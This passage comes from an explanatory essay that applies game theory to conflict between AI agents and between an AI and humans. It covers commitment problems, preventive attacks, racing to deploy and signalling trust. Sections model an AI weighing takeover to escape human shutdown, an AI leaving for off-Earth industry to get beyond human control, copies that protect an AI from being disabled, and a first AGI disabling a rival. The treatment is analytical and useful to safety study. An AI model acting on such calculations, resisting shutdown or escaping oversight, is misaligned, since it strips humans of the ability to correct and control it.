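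Schelling concluded from this that a country should want its enemy's missile submarines to be hard to find, because an enemy that feels safe has less reason to shoot first. He also concluded that a weapon that can destroy cities but not missiles is less provocative than one that can destroy missiles. For A and B, the equivalent of the less provocative weapon would be the ability to ruin a rival's finished proofs or protein designs but not to damage its defences.

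Larger arsenals can also be safer than small ones. Suppose a country needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and each enemy missile has a 50 per cent chance of destroying one. If the country has 200 missiles, the enemy has to fire just over 200 to leave fewer than 100 on average. If it has 400, the enemy has to fire more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400.

Copies could protect an AI in a similar way. If A has a 90 per cent chance of finding and disabling each copy of B, it has a 35 per cent chance of disabling all of them when there are ten, but only about a 0.5 per cent chance when there are fifty. This assumes that the copies fail independently. That is roughly true of missiles in separate silos, but identical programs share the same flaws, so one exploit might disable every copy at once.

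To deter A from attacking, B must be able to retaliate as well as survive. A backup in a vault preserves B's goals, but it can't hurt A until someone runs it on hardware with access to something A values. A also has to know that B can retaliate, which B may find hard to show if its safety depends on hiding its copies.

Backups also reduce the damage that fighting does to the agent that has them. In one example, A wins 65 per cent of the fights it starts and 55 per cent of those B starts. If backups on both sides halve both the first-strike advantage and the damage from fighting, the agents still attack once they think an attack is more likely than not, as they would without backups. Backups that don't allow retaliation make peace more stable only if they reduce the first-strike advantage by a larger proportion than they reduce the damage from fighting.

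### An AI and humans who might shut it down

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) applies similar reasoning to one AI and a human authority. The AI earns 1 unit of reward per time step while it runs. At each step, humans shut it down permanently with probability p. The AI can instead take over, which always succeeds and ends the risk of shutdown, but it gives up C units of reward to do so. The AI values a reward one step later at γ times the same reward now.

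Cooperating is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)) to the AI, and taking over is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C, where C is the penalty for taking over. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, these come to 50.25 and 99 − C, so the AI takes over if C is below 48.75. It would accept a penalty of almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove a 1 per cent risk per step. A less patient AI with γ = 0.9 would accept at most 3.74 steps' worth, even if the risk were 10 per cent per step. With γ = 0.5 and a 50 per cent risk per step, the AI wouldn't take over even if there were no penalty.

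Saklakov then lets the humans respond. They can trust the AI or try to shut it down first, and the AI can cooperate or fight. If the AI would lose nothing by taking over, the humans expect a takeover and strike first, so there is no stable peace. If it would lose by taking over, trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium. Saklakov represents an aligned AI as one that would lose enormously by taking over, because its own values forbid it.

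The model keeps p fixed when the AI decides, although Saklakov acknowledges that an AI expecting an attack would have more reason to fight. With γ = 0.99 and C = 50, for example, the AI cooperates if p is 1 per cent but takes over if p is 1.1 per cent. An AI this close to the threshold could start a war because humans became slightly more suspicious, perhaps in response to its own behaviour.

The assumption that takeover always succeeds matters even more. If a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, with γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, even an attempt that used no resources would be worthwhile only if it had at least a 51 per cent chance of success. The model therefore applies to an AI that is already sure it can win, and applies much less to weaker ones.

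Saklakov only conjectures that, among several AIs, one with something to gain from seizing power could draw the rest into conflict. For two AIs, p would be the chance that the rival attacks in each period. The rival would decide whether to attack by making the same calculation about the first AI, so treating p as fixed would make little sense.

Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, replies that the AI has a third option, which is to leave. It could cooperate with humans while building up industry in space, perhaps on Mars, which has many of the raw materials machines need. As it moved or copied its computers and factories off Earth, its risk of shutdown would fall towards zero. Fighting early would also harm the AI, because it would still depend on parts from Earth.

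Potapov's argument has no equations, but the exit is easy to add to Saklakov's model. If the AI faces a 1 per cent risk for 50 steps and none afterwards, cooperating is worth about 68.5 instead of 50.25, and the most the AI would give up to take over falls from 48.75 to about 30.5. If leaving takes 300 steps, it would still give up about 48.6. Potapov expects the project to take several decades to a century. If each step is a month, 300 steps is 25 years, so an exit that slow would hardly affect an AI with this discount rate. A more patient AI, or one facing a smaller risk, would have more reason to wait.

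The exit could also frighten humans into a preventive attack. If they expected to lose all control over the AI, they might shut it down while they still could. Potapov accepts that humans may be unable to promise continued cooperation, and that the AI may be unable to prove it won't turn on them. The exit might help even less between two AIs, since both could want the same sites in space and the first to arrive could become the stronger.

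### Do people strike first?

In laboratory experiments, many people pay to disarm a stranger who has no reason to hurt them. In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) gave each player in a pair 1,500 yen. Either player could press a button within 60 seconds. The first to press lost 100 yen, and the other player lost 1,000 yen and could no longer press. If neither pressed, both kept all their money.

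Almost half the players pressed the button to attack. In a second version, only one of the two players had a working button, and one person out of 26 used it. A spiteful player would have had the same reason to attack in both versions, so the difference is strong evidence that fear caused most of the attacks.

The game is close to a Stag Hunt, so the earlier method shows how likely an attack must be before attacking is the better choice. A player who holds back expects 1,500 − 1,000r yen, where r is the chance that the other attacks. A player who attacks expects 1,400 − 450r yen if both players are equally fast. Attacking is therefore better when r is above 18 per cent. Nearly half the players attacked, so the fear of being attacked was justified, although most of the threat came from other players who were also afraid.

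Two later experiments changed the payoffs. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, tested 399 students, some playing alone and some in groups of three. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports a version with 176 students in which an attack did less damage.

| Experiment | Starting sum (yen) | Attacker pays | Victim loses | Attacking pays if r is above | Players who attacked |
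|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues | 1,500 | 100 | 1,000 | 18% | almost half |
| Mifune and colleagues, one against one | 500 | 100 | 400 | 40% | about 40% |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 33% | 19% |

In the last experiment, the players who attacked would have earned more on average by waiting. Fewer players attacked when they had less to fear, as the theory predicts, but some still attacked when the real danger was too small to justify it.

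The 2017 experiment also divided players by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. Players attacked members of their own group about as often as members of the other group. In the original study the rates were 29 and 32 per cent, and the difference was not significant. These arbitrary groups had no history of conflict, so the result doesn't show that real enemies would treat each other as they treat their friends.

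In an experiment by Mifune and colleagues, groups of three facing one person attacked about twice as often as individuals facing each other. The researchers had instead expected people to attack groups more often than individuals, because groups seem more threatening. They suggest that a group had more to lose, since one person's attack cost its members 1,200 yen in total, or that it expected a lone opponent to panic. If the second explanation is right, a stronger party may strike first because it thinks the weaker one is afraid of it.

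All these players met once, for small sums, and couldn't talk to each other. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) studied a longer relationship, in which two people built up earnings over many rounds. In any round, one could deactivate the other, which wiped out the other's earnings, sharply reduced what they could earn later and removed their ability to strike back. Across four versions of the game, they found that people didn't attack out of pure nastiness but strongly feared that others would, and that mutual trust considerably reduced the hostility. An AI may not feel fear as human players did, but the payoffs would give it the same reason to attack, and researchers have since put language models in comparable situations.

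## Attacking before a rival grows stronger

Preventive attacks can happen even when neither agent gains by striking first. In the earlier example, B's new data centre will cut A's chance of winning a fight from 60 to 30 per cent. Suppose each agent also loses 0.1 by fighting. Today A can expect 0.5 from a fight. Once the data centre opens, B can expect 0.6 from one, so it will never again let A have more than 0.4 of the pool.

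B could try to prevent an attack by promising to keep giving A a good share. Fearon explained that A might not believe this promise, because B can demand more once it is stronger. A will then do better to give in than to fight, so B will gain by breaking its promise. Even if A knows B's strength and goals exactly, it may attack now to avoid having to accept a worse deal later.

### The most a growing rival can offer

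Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how much the growing side can credibly offer. Here is the calculation in terms of A and B.

1. Holding the whole pool forever is worth 1. Let d be the weight A puts on everything after the data centre opens, so the time before it opens has a weight of 1 − d.
2. If A attacks now and wins, it keeps the whole pool for good. The damage from fighting lasts just as long. With p1 as A's chance of winning today, attacking is worth p1 − a.
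3. Until the data centre opens, the most B can give A is the whole pool, which is worth 1 − d.
4. Afterwards A's chance of winning is p2. B could then expect 1 − p2 − b from a fight and won't accept less, so A can get at most p2 + b.
5. A therefore attacks if p1 − a is greater than (1 − d) + d(p2 + b).

The table shows the result when d is 0.9.

| A's chance after the shift | Attacking now is worth | The most B can credibly offer | A attacks? |
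|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.64 | no |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.55 | no |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.46 | yes |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.37 | yes |

The cutoff is a chance of about 0.34. Below that, A attacks even if B offers everything it has today.

B may offer less than the maximum. In Fearon's model, the growing side makes take-it-or-leave-it demands, so the declining side later gets only what it could expect from a fight. If B bargained this way, A could expect only p2 − a later, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 would be enough to make it attack. A rival known for hard bargaining can therefore grow less before it provokes an attack.

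Fearon also pointed out that the declining side has its own commitment problem. If A could commit to fighting rather than accepting larger demands, B would gain nothing by making them, and A would not need to attack now.

Before 1914, Russia had the same problem as B. It might have liked to promise Austria not to press too hard in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have pressed anyway, and Austria would have had to accept it. In Fearon's view, this made the promise hardly worth making. He did not think this caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

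### Fast and slow shifts

A slower shift gives B more time to compensate A. Suppose A's chance falls from 0.6 to 0.3 in three equal steps instead of one, with the same 0.9 weight on the future at each step. B can give A the whole pool for three periods before the shift is complete. Those three periods are worth 0.27 to A, and 0.4 of the pool from then on is worth another 0.29. The total of 0.56 is more than the 0.5 A can expect from attacking, so peace is possible, even though A ends up as weak as it would after a single-step shift.

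Sometimes the thing in dispute is a source of power. For example, an agent that wins some computer chips through bargaining can use them to win more. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon suggests that Finnish leaders refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. The result was a war that both sides would have liked to avoid.

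Fearon found that the two sides never fight if such concessions are small and each changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. The stronger side keeps asking for a little more, and the weaker side is always just willing to agree. Fighting becomes possible when one concession makes the odds jump, as when a mountain pass changes hands. Powell showed that the jump has to be fairly large if war does lasting damage. When a war would destroy a fifth of what is in dispute, only a jump of at least 25 percentage points makes fighting certain.

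Powell treats first-strike advantages as another sudden shift, since an agent that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike first.

### Why patience can lead to fighting

People usually expect patience to help keep the peace, because a patient agent cares more about the future benefits of cooperation. In the preventive calculation it often does the opposite. With today's odds at 0.6 and costs of 0.1 each, A attacks in these cases:

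| Weight on the time after the shift (d) | A attacks if its chance will fall below |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | never |
| 0.7 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.39 |

An impatient A takes the whole pool now and deals with B later. A very patient A attacks whenever its chance of winning will fall by more than about 0.2, which is the combined losses from fighting. The weight also rises if the data centre will open sooner, so an earlier opening has the same effect as making A more patient.

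Tingley, a political scientist, likewise concluded that when bargaining strength is going to shift, war becomes more likely as the chance of further dealings rises. Most research on repeated dealings suggests the opposite, but it usually concerns parties who meet again in much the same position and can punish each other for cheating. Here, the winner of a fight may never have to deal with the loser again.

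Patience can encourage fighting even when neither side is growing stronger. Powell considers two states that can deter each other but must pay for armies indefinitely. President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union forever might "drive us to war" or into dictatorship.

Suppose A and B are equally strong and each uses 0.12 of the pool for defence in every period, which leaves each with 0.38. A fight would ruin half the pool for one period, but the winner would then own all of it and could stop defending it. Each agent can expect 0.13 in the period of the fight and 0.5 in every later one. If d is the discount factor, fighting is better than an armed peace when 0.13(1 − d) + 0.5d > 0.38, which is true for d above about 0.68.

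The economists Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas made an argument of this kind in 2000. In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) tested it in a laboratory experiment where the two sides couldn't make agreements about how heavily to arm. As predicted, people were more likely to choose destructive conflict when the future mattered more. The experiment is good evidence that the incentive affects human choices, and an AI that calculated well would presumably notice it too.

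*The Costs of Conflict* objects that these models assume a fight with fists is as destructive as a fight with tanks. Agents that expect to fight will arm, and heavy weapons may ruin the prize. If the fight between A and B destroyed 30 per cent of the pool for good, each could expect only 0.35 in later periods, less than the 0.38 they get from an armed peace. No amount of patience would then justify fighting. Patience makes war attractive only when the damage is temporary, or small compared with what the winner gains.

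Thompson argues that a patient AI would leave people enough to keep producing, but the same patience might lead it to attack another AI that could one day threaten its income.

### Growth that a rival can't see

So far A has known exactly what B was building. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in 2014 that such knowledge should often prevent war, because large and rapid shifts in power usually come from deliberate military investments, such as nuclear programmes, which an agent can choose not to make. Economic growth rarely produces such shifts, a point Monteiro and Debs (2018) also make in *An Economic Theory of War*.

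Suppose A holds 0.6 of the pool, B holds 0.4, and A can see whether B starts work on its data centre. If B starts, A attacks, and B can expect only 0.3. B does better to keep its 0.4 and not build, so the threat of a preventive attack stops the project and no attack takes place.

If A can't see the project, B is tempted to build in secret, and A has to guess. If A does nothing and B is building, A keeps 0.6 for now and gets 0.3 later, provided B settles for a division that matches the new odds. Together, these are worth 0.33 to A. If B isn't building, doing nothing is worth 0.6. Attacking is worth 0.5 either way, so A attacks if it thinks there is more than a 37 per cent chance that B is building. A may therefore attack a rival that was building nothing. The best-known case is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States justified by weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

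A large data centre is hard to hide, but a better training method can make its chips far more useful without any outward sign. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. This is a problem in this model because B is hard to catch and cannot easily prove its innocence.

Better information can also lead to war. Powell notes that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain about Hitler's aims. If A learns for sure that B is building and can't stop, A attacks.

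### How quickly AI could shift power

Goldstein thinks power shifts would be especially dangerous between humanity and AIs of roughly human ability. He gives three reasons to expect AIs to gain on people:

- **Scaling.** Researchers have found that language models improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, and developers have a financial incentive to keep using more.
- **Sudden gains.** As models grow, they sometimes become able to do a task that smaller models couldn't do at all.
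- **Self-improvement.** AIs that help to build better AIs could make progress faster and faster.

Goldstein worries most about sudden gains, because bargaining can cope with gradual shifts more easily. A fast shift also gives the declining side less time to build up its strength or find allies. He cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as a case of a state acting before a rival could make such a gain. The growing side may also expect an attack and strike first if that would improve its odds.

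The argument about sudden gains is incomplete because the evidence for such gains comes from test scores, which Goldstein himself finds hard to convert into odds of winning. An AI might become more dangerous if it suddenly learned to break into any server, but not if it suddenly learned to do arithmetic.

Goldstein also thinks people and AIs would struggle to compromise on whether AIs may improve themselves or whether people may keep an off-switch, because any deal on either would itself shift power. But a deal can shift power without leading to war. In the first table, A tolerates a fall to 0.4 and attacks only if it expects a fall to 0.3. People might likewise tolerate some self-improvement, as long as they could tell when it was about to go too far.

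A rivalry between two AIs may differ from one between people and an AI, because both AIs can grow. If each doubles its capacity every month and B started two months later, A always has four times as much as B. If the odds of winning a fight depend on that ratio, they never change, and neither has a reason to attack preventively. But if self-improvement makes each doubling faster than the last, A's lead widens, and B has a reason to attack before it falls too far behind.

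Rendall and colleagues consider whether the United States or China would start a war over superintelligence, and give several reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing the data centres of a country with nuclear weapons would be extremely dangerous. They think the risk of war would be higher if one side's AIs were visibly improving themselves at great speed. Two of the reasons for doubt may not apply to a conflict between two AIs, because an AI is less likely than a politician to dismiss superintelligence, and its rival may have no nuclear weapons.

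### A leader and the rival behind it

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled the most extreme case, in which one AI becomes dangerous before any other. They use "AGI" to mean an artificial general intelligence that plans strategically and seeks power. The first AGI to appear wants to disable the second before the second can protect itself. Three lengths of time decide whether it can:

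- attack time, which the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack;
- lag time, by which the second AGI trails the first;
- defence time, which the second AGI needs to put up a defence.

The leader succeeds if the attack time is shorter than the lag time plus the defence time. Suppose an attack takes 30 days, the lag is 15 days and a defence takes 3. The second AGI is safe from day 18, so the leader is too late. If an attack takes 6 days and the lag is 60, the attack is over before the second AGI becomes a serious opponent. The time each AGI takes to become dangerous doesn't affect the result, because the model assumes it is the same for both.

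Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to turn guesses about them into a probability. The leader is certain to succeed if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. Someone who expects a lag of months, and attacks and defences that take days, might put the leader's chance of success at 92 per cent or more. The chance could be higher because the lag and the defence time might together exceed the attack time even when neither does alone. In the 30-day example, with a few days' uncertainty about each figure, the leader's chance is only about 0.3 per cent.

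These probabilities illustrate the method and are not forecasts, though Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards expecting the leader to have the advantage. In computer security, an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, so a defender with few resources will usually lose, but one with enough resources to find nearly every flaw may do much better.

In the simple model, the leader attacks whenever it can. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein later let the leader weigh the risks. Suppose victory is worth 1 to the leader, peace is worth 0.7 and a failed attack is worth 0. With a 92 per cent chance of success, attacking has an expected value of 0.92, so the leader attacks. If retaliation would lower the value of a failed attack to −3, the expected value of attacking falls to 0.68 and the leader holds back. They conclude that the leader will nearly always attack unless failure carries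 a substantial penalty.

An AGI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has less reason to attack. If it is behind, the real leader may destroy it while it is preparing, so it does better to work on its defences first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who think several AGIs would probably be safer for people than one, see this uncertainty as useful.

None of these versions lets the two AGIs make a deal, but the leader, A, can still attack when a deal is possible. Suppose A would win 92 per cent of fights now, but B's defences will soon make the odds even. If each side would lose 0.1 by fighting and d is 0.9, attacking is worth 0.82 to A, and the most B can credibly offer is 0.64. A attacks unless its losses from fighting would exceed 0.28, nearly three times those in the other examples.

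If A's lead were permanent, however, B could let it keep 0.9 of the pool indefinitely. Both would prefer this to a fight, since A could get only 0.82 by attacking and B would almost certainly lose. The assumption that the leader always attacks is therefore most plausible when the lead is large and won't last.

### Racing to deploy first

An agent can also act too early without attacking anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two developers (companies or states) racing to build AGI. The first to deploy it wins nearly everything, but if the AGI turns out to be misaligned, both suffer the same catastrophe, whoever deployed it.

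Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, and the AGI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe. The developer that comes second gets nothing.

| Loss to each developer from a catastrophe | Expected value of deploying first | Expected value of coming second | Advantage of being first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −60 | −100 | 40 |
| 2,000 | −960 | −1,000 | 40 |

Both developers would be better off if neither deployed, which is worth 0. Yet each would rather be first than second, and the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect how strongly, because a developer suffers the same loss either way. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". With a loss of 200, it runs from a prize of 20, above which being first is better than being second, to 220, above which deploying is worth the risk. A larger loss makes the region wider.

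A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry, and that reason grows stronger the worse a catastrophe would be. If it believes its own AGI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50 per cent chance, its advantage from going first rises from 40 to 70.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so each side has more reason to wait when a war would be more destructive.

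The result depends heavily on assuming that the other developer will certainly deploy. Suppose instead that a developer thinks its rival will deploy with probability r if the developer waits. With a loss of 200, waiting is worth −100r and deploying is worth −60, so the developer should deploy only if r is above 60 per cent. With a loss of 2,000, it should deploy only if r is above 96 per cent. The size of the catastrophe now matters a great deal, and the race looks like a Stag Hunt. Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, found in 2025 that restraint can be stable when the catastrophe would cost more than the winner stands to gain. Tan replies that their model describes the situation before a race begins, while his describes one already under way. That distinction is fair, but it means that Tan's model explains only why a race is hard to stop once it has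 started.

The model is about developers, and an AGI wouldn't see its own misalignment with its developer as a catastrophe. Two AIs would face a similar problem to the developers' if each were racing to build a more capable successor that might not share its goals. Each might take a risk with its successor that it would never take without a rival.

### Slowing growth, paying compensation and sharing the gains

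Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AIs gain abilities and preventing them from improving themselves. Such a limit could still allow some growth. In the first example, B would be safe from a preventive attack as long as A's chance fell no lower than 0.35. B should welcome that limit, because it could then expect at least 0.495 of the pool's total value, compared with 0.3 if A attacked.

The limit would be hard to maintain because B would gain by ignoring it once B was strong enough, and A knows this. A limit on chips might be enforceable while someone else controls the supply, but a limit on better algorithms would be much harder to check.

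Monitoring can also make the last stage of a race more dangerous. Tan argues that it calms both sides while the technology is still far off, since each can see that the other isn't about to win. But when one developer gets close, the other can see that it is about to lose and may rush out an unsafe system. Monitoring could also make the leader among Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's uncertain AGIs less cautious, because an AGI that learned it was ahead would lose one of its reasons for caution.

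Compensation may be easier to trust than a promise of restraint, because the giver would have to fight to take it back. Fearon notes that a growing state can avoid an attack by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. B could similarly give A enough chips to keep A's chance above 0.34. But if the transfer were large enough to raise A's chance from 0.6 to 0.9, B would become the declining side, and by the same calculation it would do better to attack A before the chips arrived.

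Trade can also help prevent an attack. In the first example, A prefers attacking by only 0.04, so gains from trade worth 0.05 would be enough to keep the peace, provided they continued after B had grown.

Tan suggests changing the payoffs of the race, for example by making developers put up a deposit that they lose if they deploy an unsafe AGI. Only the first developer to deploy would lose its deposit, so the loss doesn't cancel out when a developer compares deploying first with letting its rival do so. For the developers to wait as long as is best for them jointly, the deposit would have to be twice what each would lose in a catastrophe. Tan accepts that nobody could put up that much against the end of civilisation, but smaller deposits would still discourage some reckless deployments. The scheme also needs an authority strong enough to hold the money, and two AIs more powerful than any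 government wouldn't have one.

The other way is to share the prize. If the second developer were guaranteed half, neither would gain by being first. In the example with a loss of 200, a share of about 48 per cent is enough to make both wait as long as they should. Even a much smaller share would make them hurry less.

But this brings back B's original problem. The winner of the race would be so powerful that nobody could force it to share, so it would keep a promise to share only if it had its own reasons to. A joint project might avoid this if the system needed both developers' approval for every important action. Neither developer would then have to trust the other with sole control, provided that the system itself couldn't bypass the approval requirement.

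## Uncertainty about another agent's future goals

In the preventive attacks described so far, B's strength changed while its goals stayed the same. In other cases, A may know exactly how strong B will be next year but not what goals B will have.

A can be unsure what B wants now, whether B's goals will change, and what B's successor will want. Small doubts on each point add up. Suppose A is 90 per cent sure that B is friendly, meaning that B would rather keep the present division of the pool than fight. A is also 90 per cent sure that a friendly B will stay friendly until its developers replace it, and 80 per cent sure that the successor will then be friendly too. A can then be only about 65 per cent sure that all three are true. B might be able to convince A that it is friendly now, but it can't promise much about the rest, because it may not know what its developers will do.

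### How likely a hostile turn has to be

Suppose B is friendly today, but its developers will retrain it next month and might make it hostile. As in an earlier example, A holds 0.6 of the pool, wins 65 per cent of the fights it starts and 55 per cent of those B starts, and loses 0.1 by fighting.

- If A waits and B stays friendly, A gets 0.6.
- If A waits and B turns hostile and strikes first, A gets 0.45.
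- If A strikes now, it gets 0.55.

If h is the chance that B will turn hostile, waiting is worth 0.6 − 0.15h to A, so A attacks if h is above one third. With the same numbers, the threshold was one half when both agents chose at the same moment. It is lower here because A can attack before B wants to fight, whereas in the earlier case A's attack might have met an attack by B.

Compared with peace, A loses 0.05 by attacking and would lose 0.15 from a hostile turn, so the threshold is 0.05/0.15, or one third. Patell and Guest (2026) derive the same ratio in *Demonstrating Restraint* for states that fear what the United States might do with very powerful AI. In their model, a state holds back only if the chance of a hostile turn is at most c/V, where c is its loss from a preventive war and V is its loss if the rival overpowers it. If V is 100 times c, any chance above 1 per cent is enough to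 make the state attack. The same calculation can apply to AI agents.

A's estimate of B's future power changes the threshold. The table keeps A's share at 0.6 and the value of striking now at 0.55.

| A's chance of winning if a hostile B strikes later | What A then gets | A attacks now if the chance of a hostile turn is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.55 | never |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 33% |
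| 0.45 | 0.35 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 11% |

In the top row, B stays so weak that A loses nothing by letting it strike first, so A can leave B alone however uncertain B's goals are. In the bottom row, B grows much stronger, and a one-in-eight chance that B is hostile is enough to make A attack.

A's choice also depends on whether the two changes happen together. Suppose A sees a 20 per cent chance that B will turn hostile and a 20 per cent chance that B will grow as much as in the bottom row. If B doesn't grow, A expects it to stay as weak as in the top row. If the two changes are independent, waiting is worth about 0.57 and A waits. If B grows only when it turns hostile, waiting is worth 0.51 and A attacks. AIs are more like the second case, because a new model can bring new abilities and new goals at the same time.

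If a warning gave A an even chance of noticing the hostile turn in time to strike first, its threshold would rise from one third to one half. The political scientist Robert Jervis made a similar point about states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), where he compared Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island and could wait for an aggressor to show itself. Austria had strong neighbours and would have been in grave danger if it had waited, so it claimed a right to interfere early in other countries' affairs.

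The risk may also recur with every retraining. Let δ be the weight A puts on everything after the next retraining. One more period of peace gains A 0.05 × (1 − δ) compared with attacking now, and A loses 0.10 × δ if the rival turns hostile. If A expects no warning, it attacks when the risk from each retraining is above 0.5(1 − δ)/δ. That is about 5.6 per cent for δ = 0.9 and only 0.5 per cent for δ = 0.99. A patient agent therefore has a strong reason to attack a rival that is often retrained, even if each retraining is unlikely to make the rival hostile.

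### Can anyone know what a rival will want?

The political scientist Robert Jervis pointed out that even leaders who are content with the status quo cannot bind themselves or their successors to stay content. He also described the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. Before 1914, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping lanes, but the same navy could seize Germany's colonies and trade. Defensive preparations are therefore weak evidence of a state's goals. Similarly, if agent B buys chips, agent A can't tell from the purchase whether B will use them to design proteins or to break into A's systems.

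Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, took the most pessimistic view. He explained in a policy brief the next year, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, that only a handful of people know a state's plans for using force, and they have reasons to hide them. A state's ideology is a poor guide to its intentions, and so are its weapons, since governments at the 1932 World Disarmament Conference couldn't separate offensive arms from defensive ones. Past behaviour helps only if the same leader has the same goals in the same circumstances. Future intentions are even harder to know, because leaders are replaced or change their minds. Rosato concluded that intense competition between the United States and a risen China was practically inevitable.

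Rosato's evidence supports his claim that states can't be sure of each other's intentions, but this doesn't mean they must treat each other as enemies. In the example, A leaves B alone even if it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B will turn hostile. Whether uncertainty leads to conflict depends on how much uncertainty there is and how bad a mistake would be.

Costly signals might reduce it. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a version of Kydd's model in which two agents play the same game twice:

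| Outcome for an agent | If it is friendly | If it is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits a cooperator | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other exploits it | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the stakes in the first round are k times those in the second, and each agent thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is friendly. Friendly agents cooperate in the first round, and cooperate in the second only if the other agent cooperated in the first. A hostile agent expects a payoff of (k + 2)/3 − 2k/3 if it pretends to be friendly, and 2k/3 if it exploits the other at once, so pretending is worthwhile only if k is below two thirds. A friendly agent does better to cooperate as long as k is below 2. When k is between two thirds and 2, only friendly agents cooperate in the first round, so cooperation proves that an agent is friendly.

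Kydd found that a suitable range of stakes exists no matter how little the players trust each other. But with these payoffs, the range shrinks quickly as trust falls. If each agent thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the other is friendly, k has to be between 0.2 and 0.25, and agents that slightly misjudge each other's payoffs could easily miss that range.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them students. Pairs of friendly players cooperated most often when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as the theory predicts. But when each player had only a one-in-three chance of being friendly, friendly pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. AIs might calculate better than students, but the players' problem was easier than A's, because nobody's goals changed between rounds.

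A rival's growth makes signals less useful. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) argues that a state has more trouble showing that its goals are compatible with another's than showing that it is willing to fight. A hostile state that is still growing has good reason to behave well until it is strong. In Kydd's model, this means the second round matters much more than the first. If the second round is worth 100 times as much as the first, k is 0.01, and a hostile agent will give up its first-round gains to look friendly.

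Yoder adds that honest signals of friendliness often harm honest states too. A country that disarms to reassure one neighbour exposes itself to the others. If B gave up its cyberweapons to reassure A, it would likewise expose itself to a third AI that was watching.

Patell and Guest show that some costs can't work as signals. Suppose B is about to become overwhelmingly powerful, and a preventive attack by A would cost B 5. A restrained B would pay up to 5 to avoid the attack. An aggressive B would pay up to 15, because the attack would also deprive it of the 10 it expected to gain by overpowering A later. An aggressive B would therefore pay any sum that a restrained B would, so A learns nothing from seeing B burn money.

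A deposit that B loses only if it attacks is better. If the deposit is worth more than 10, even an aggressive B does better by leaving A alone, so A no longer needs to know which kind of B it faces. The deposit has to be valuable to B under the goals it might acquire later as well as those it has now. It also has to stay valuable after B has become far more powerful, which is hard if B's growth makes today's wealth trivial by comparison.

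### What is different about an AI's goals

An AI's future goals may in one way be easier to predict than a government's, because the AI has a reason to keep the goals it has, while human leaders change their minds without judging the change by their current goals. For example, an agent that wants mathematical proofs will judge any proposed change to its goals by how many proofs would result, and wanting something else usually leads to fewer.

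Other people can quickly change an AI's goals. Patell and Guest note that anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can cheaply undo its training to refuse certain requests. A therefore needs to know that B was friendly when tested, that nobody has altered B since, and that B's owners aren't secretly running another system. Patell and Guest say the technology for checking such claims is still at an early stage.

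The more copies of B there are, the more likely it is that at least one will acquire hostile goals. If B runs as 20 copies and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of acquiring such goals, the chance that at least one does is about one in three. A single hostile copy may be too weak to do much harm, though, and the others could help to stop it.

There is still little evidence on how stable AI goals are or how easily others can read them, and it comes from language models with little power. Experiments by Cook and colleagues on dividing money and by Zhang and colleagues on gambles suggest that testing an AI in one setting is a poor way to predict what it will do in another, and Redwood Research learned little by asking a model what it wanted. Developers can at least test an AI thousands of times in staged situations, which nobody can do with a foreign minister, but a rival will rarely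 have that kind of access.

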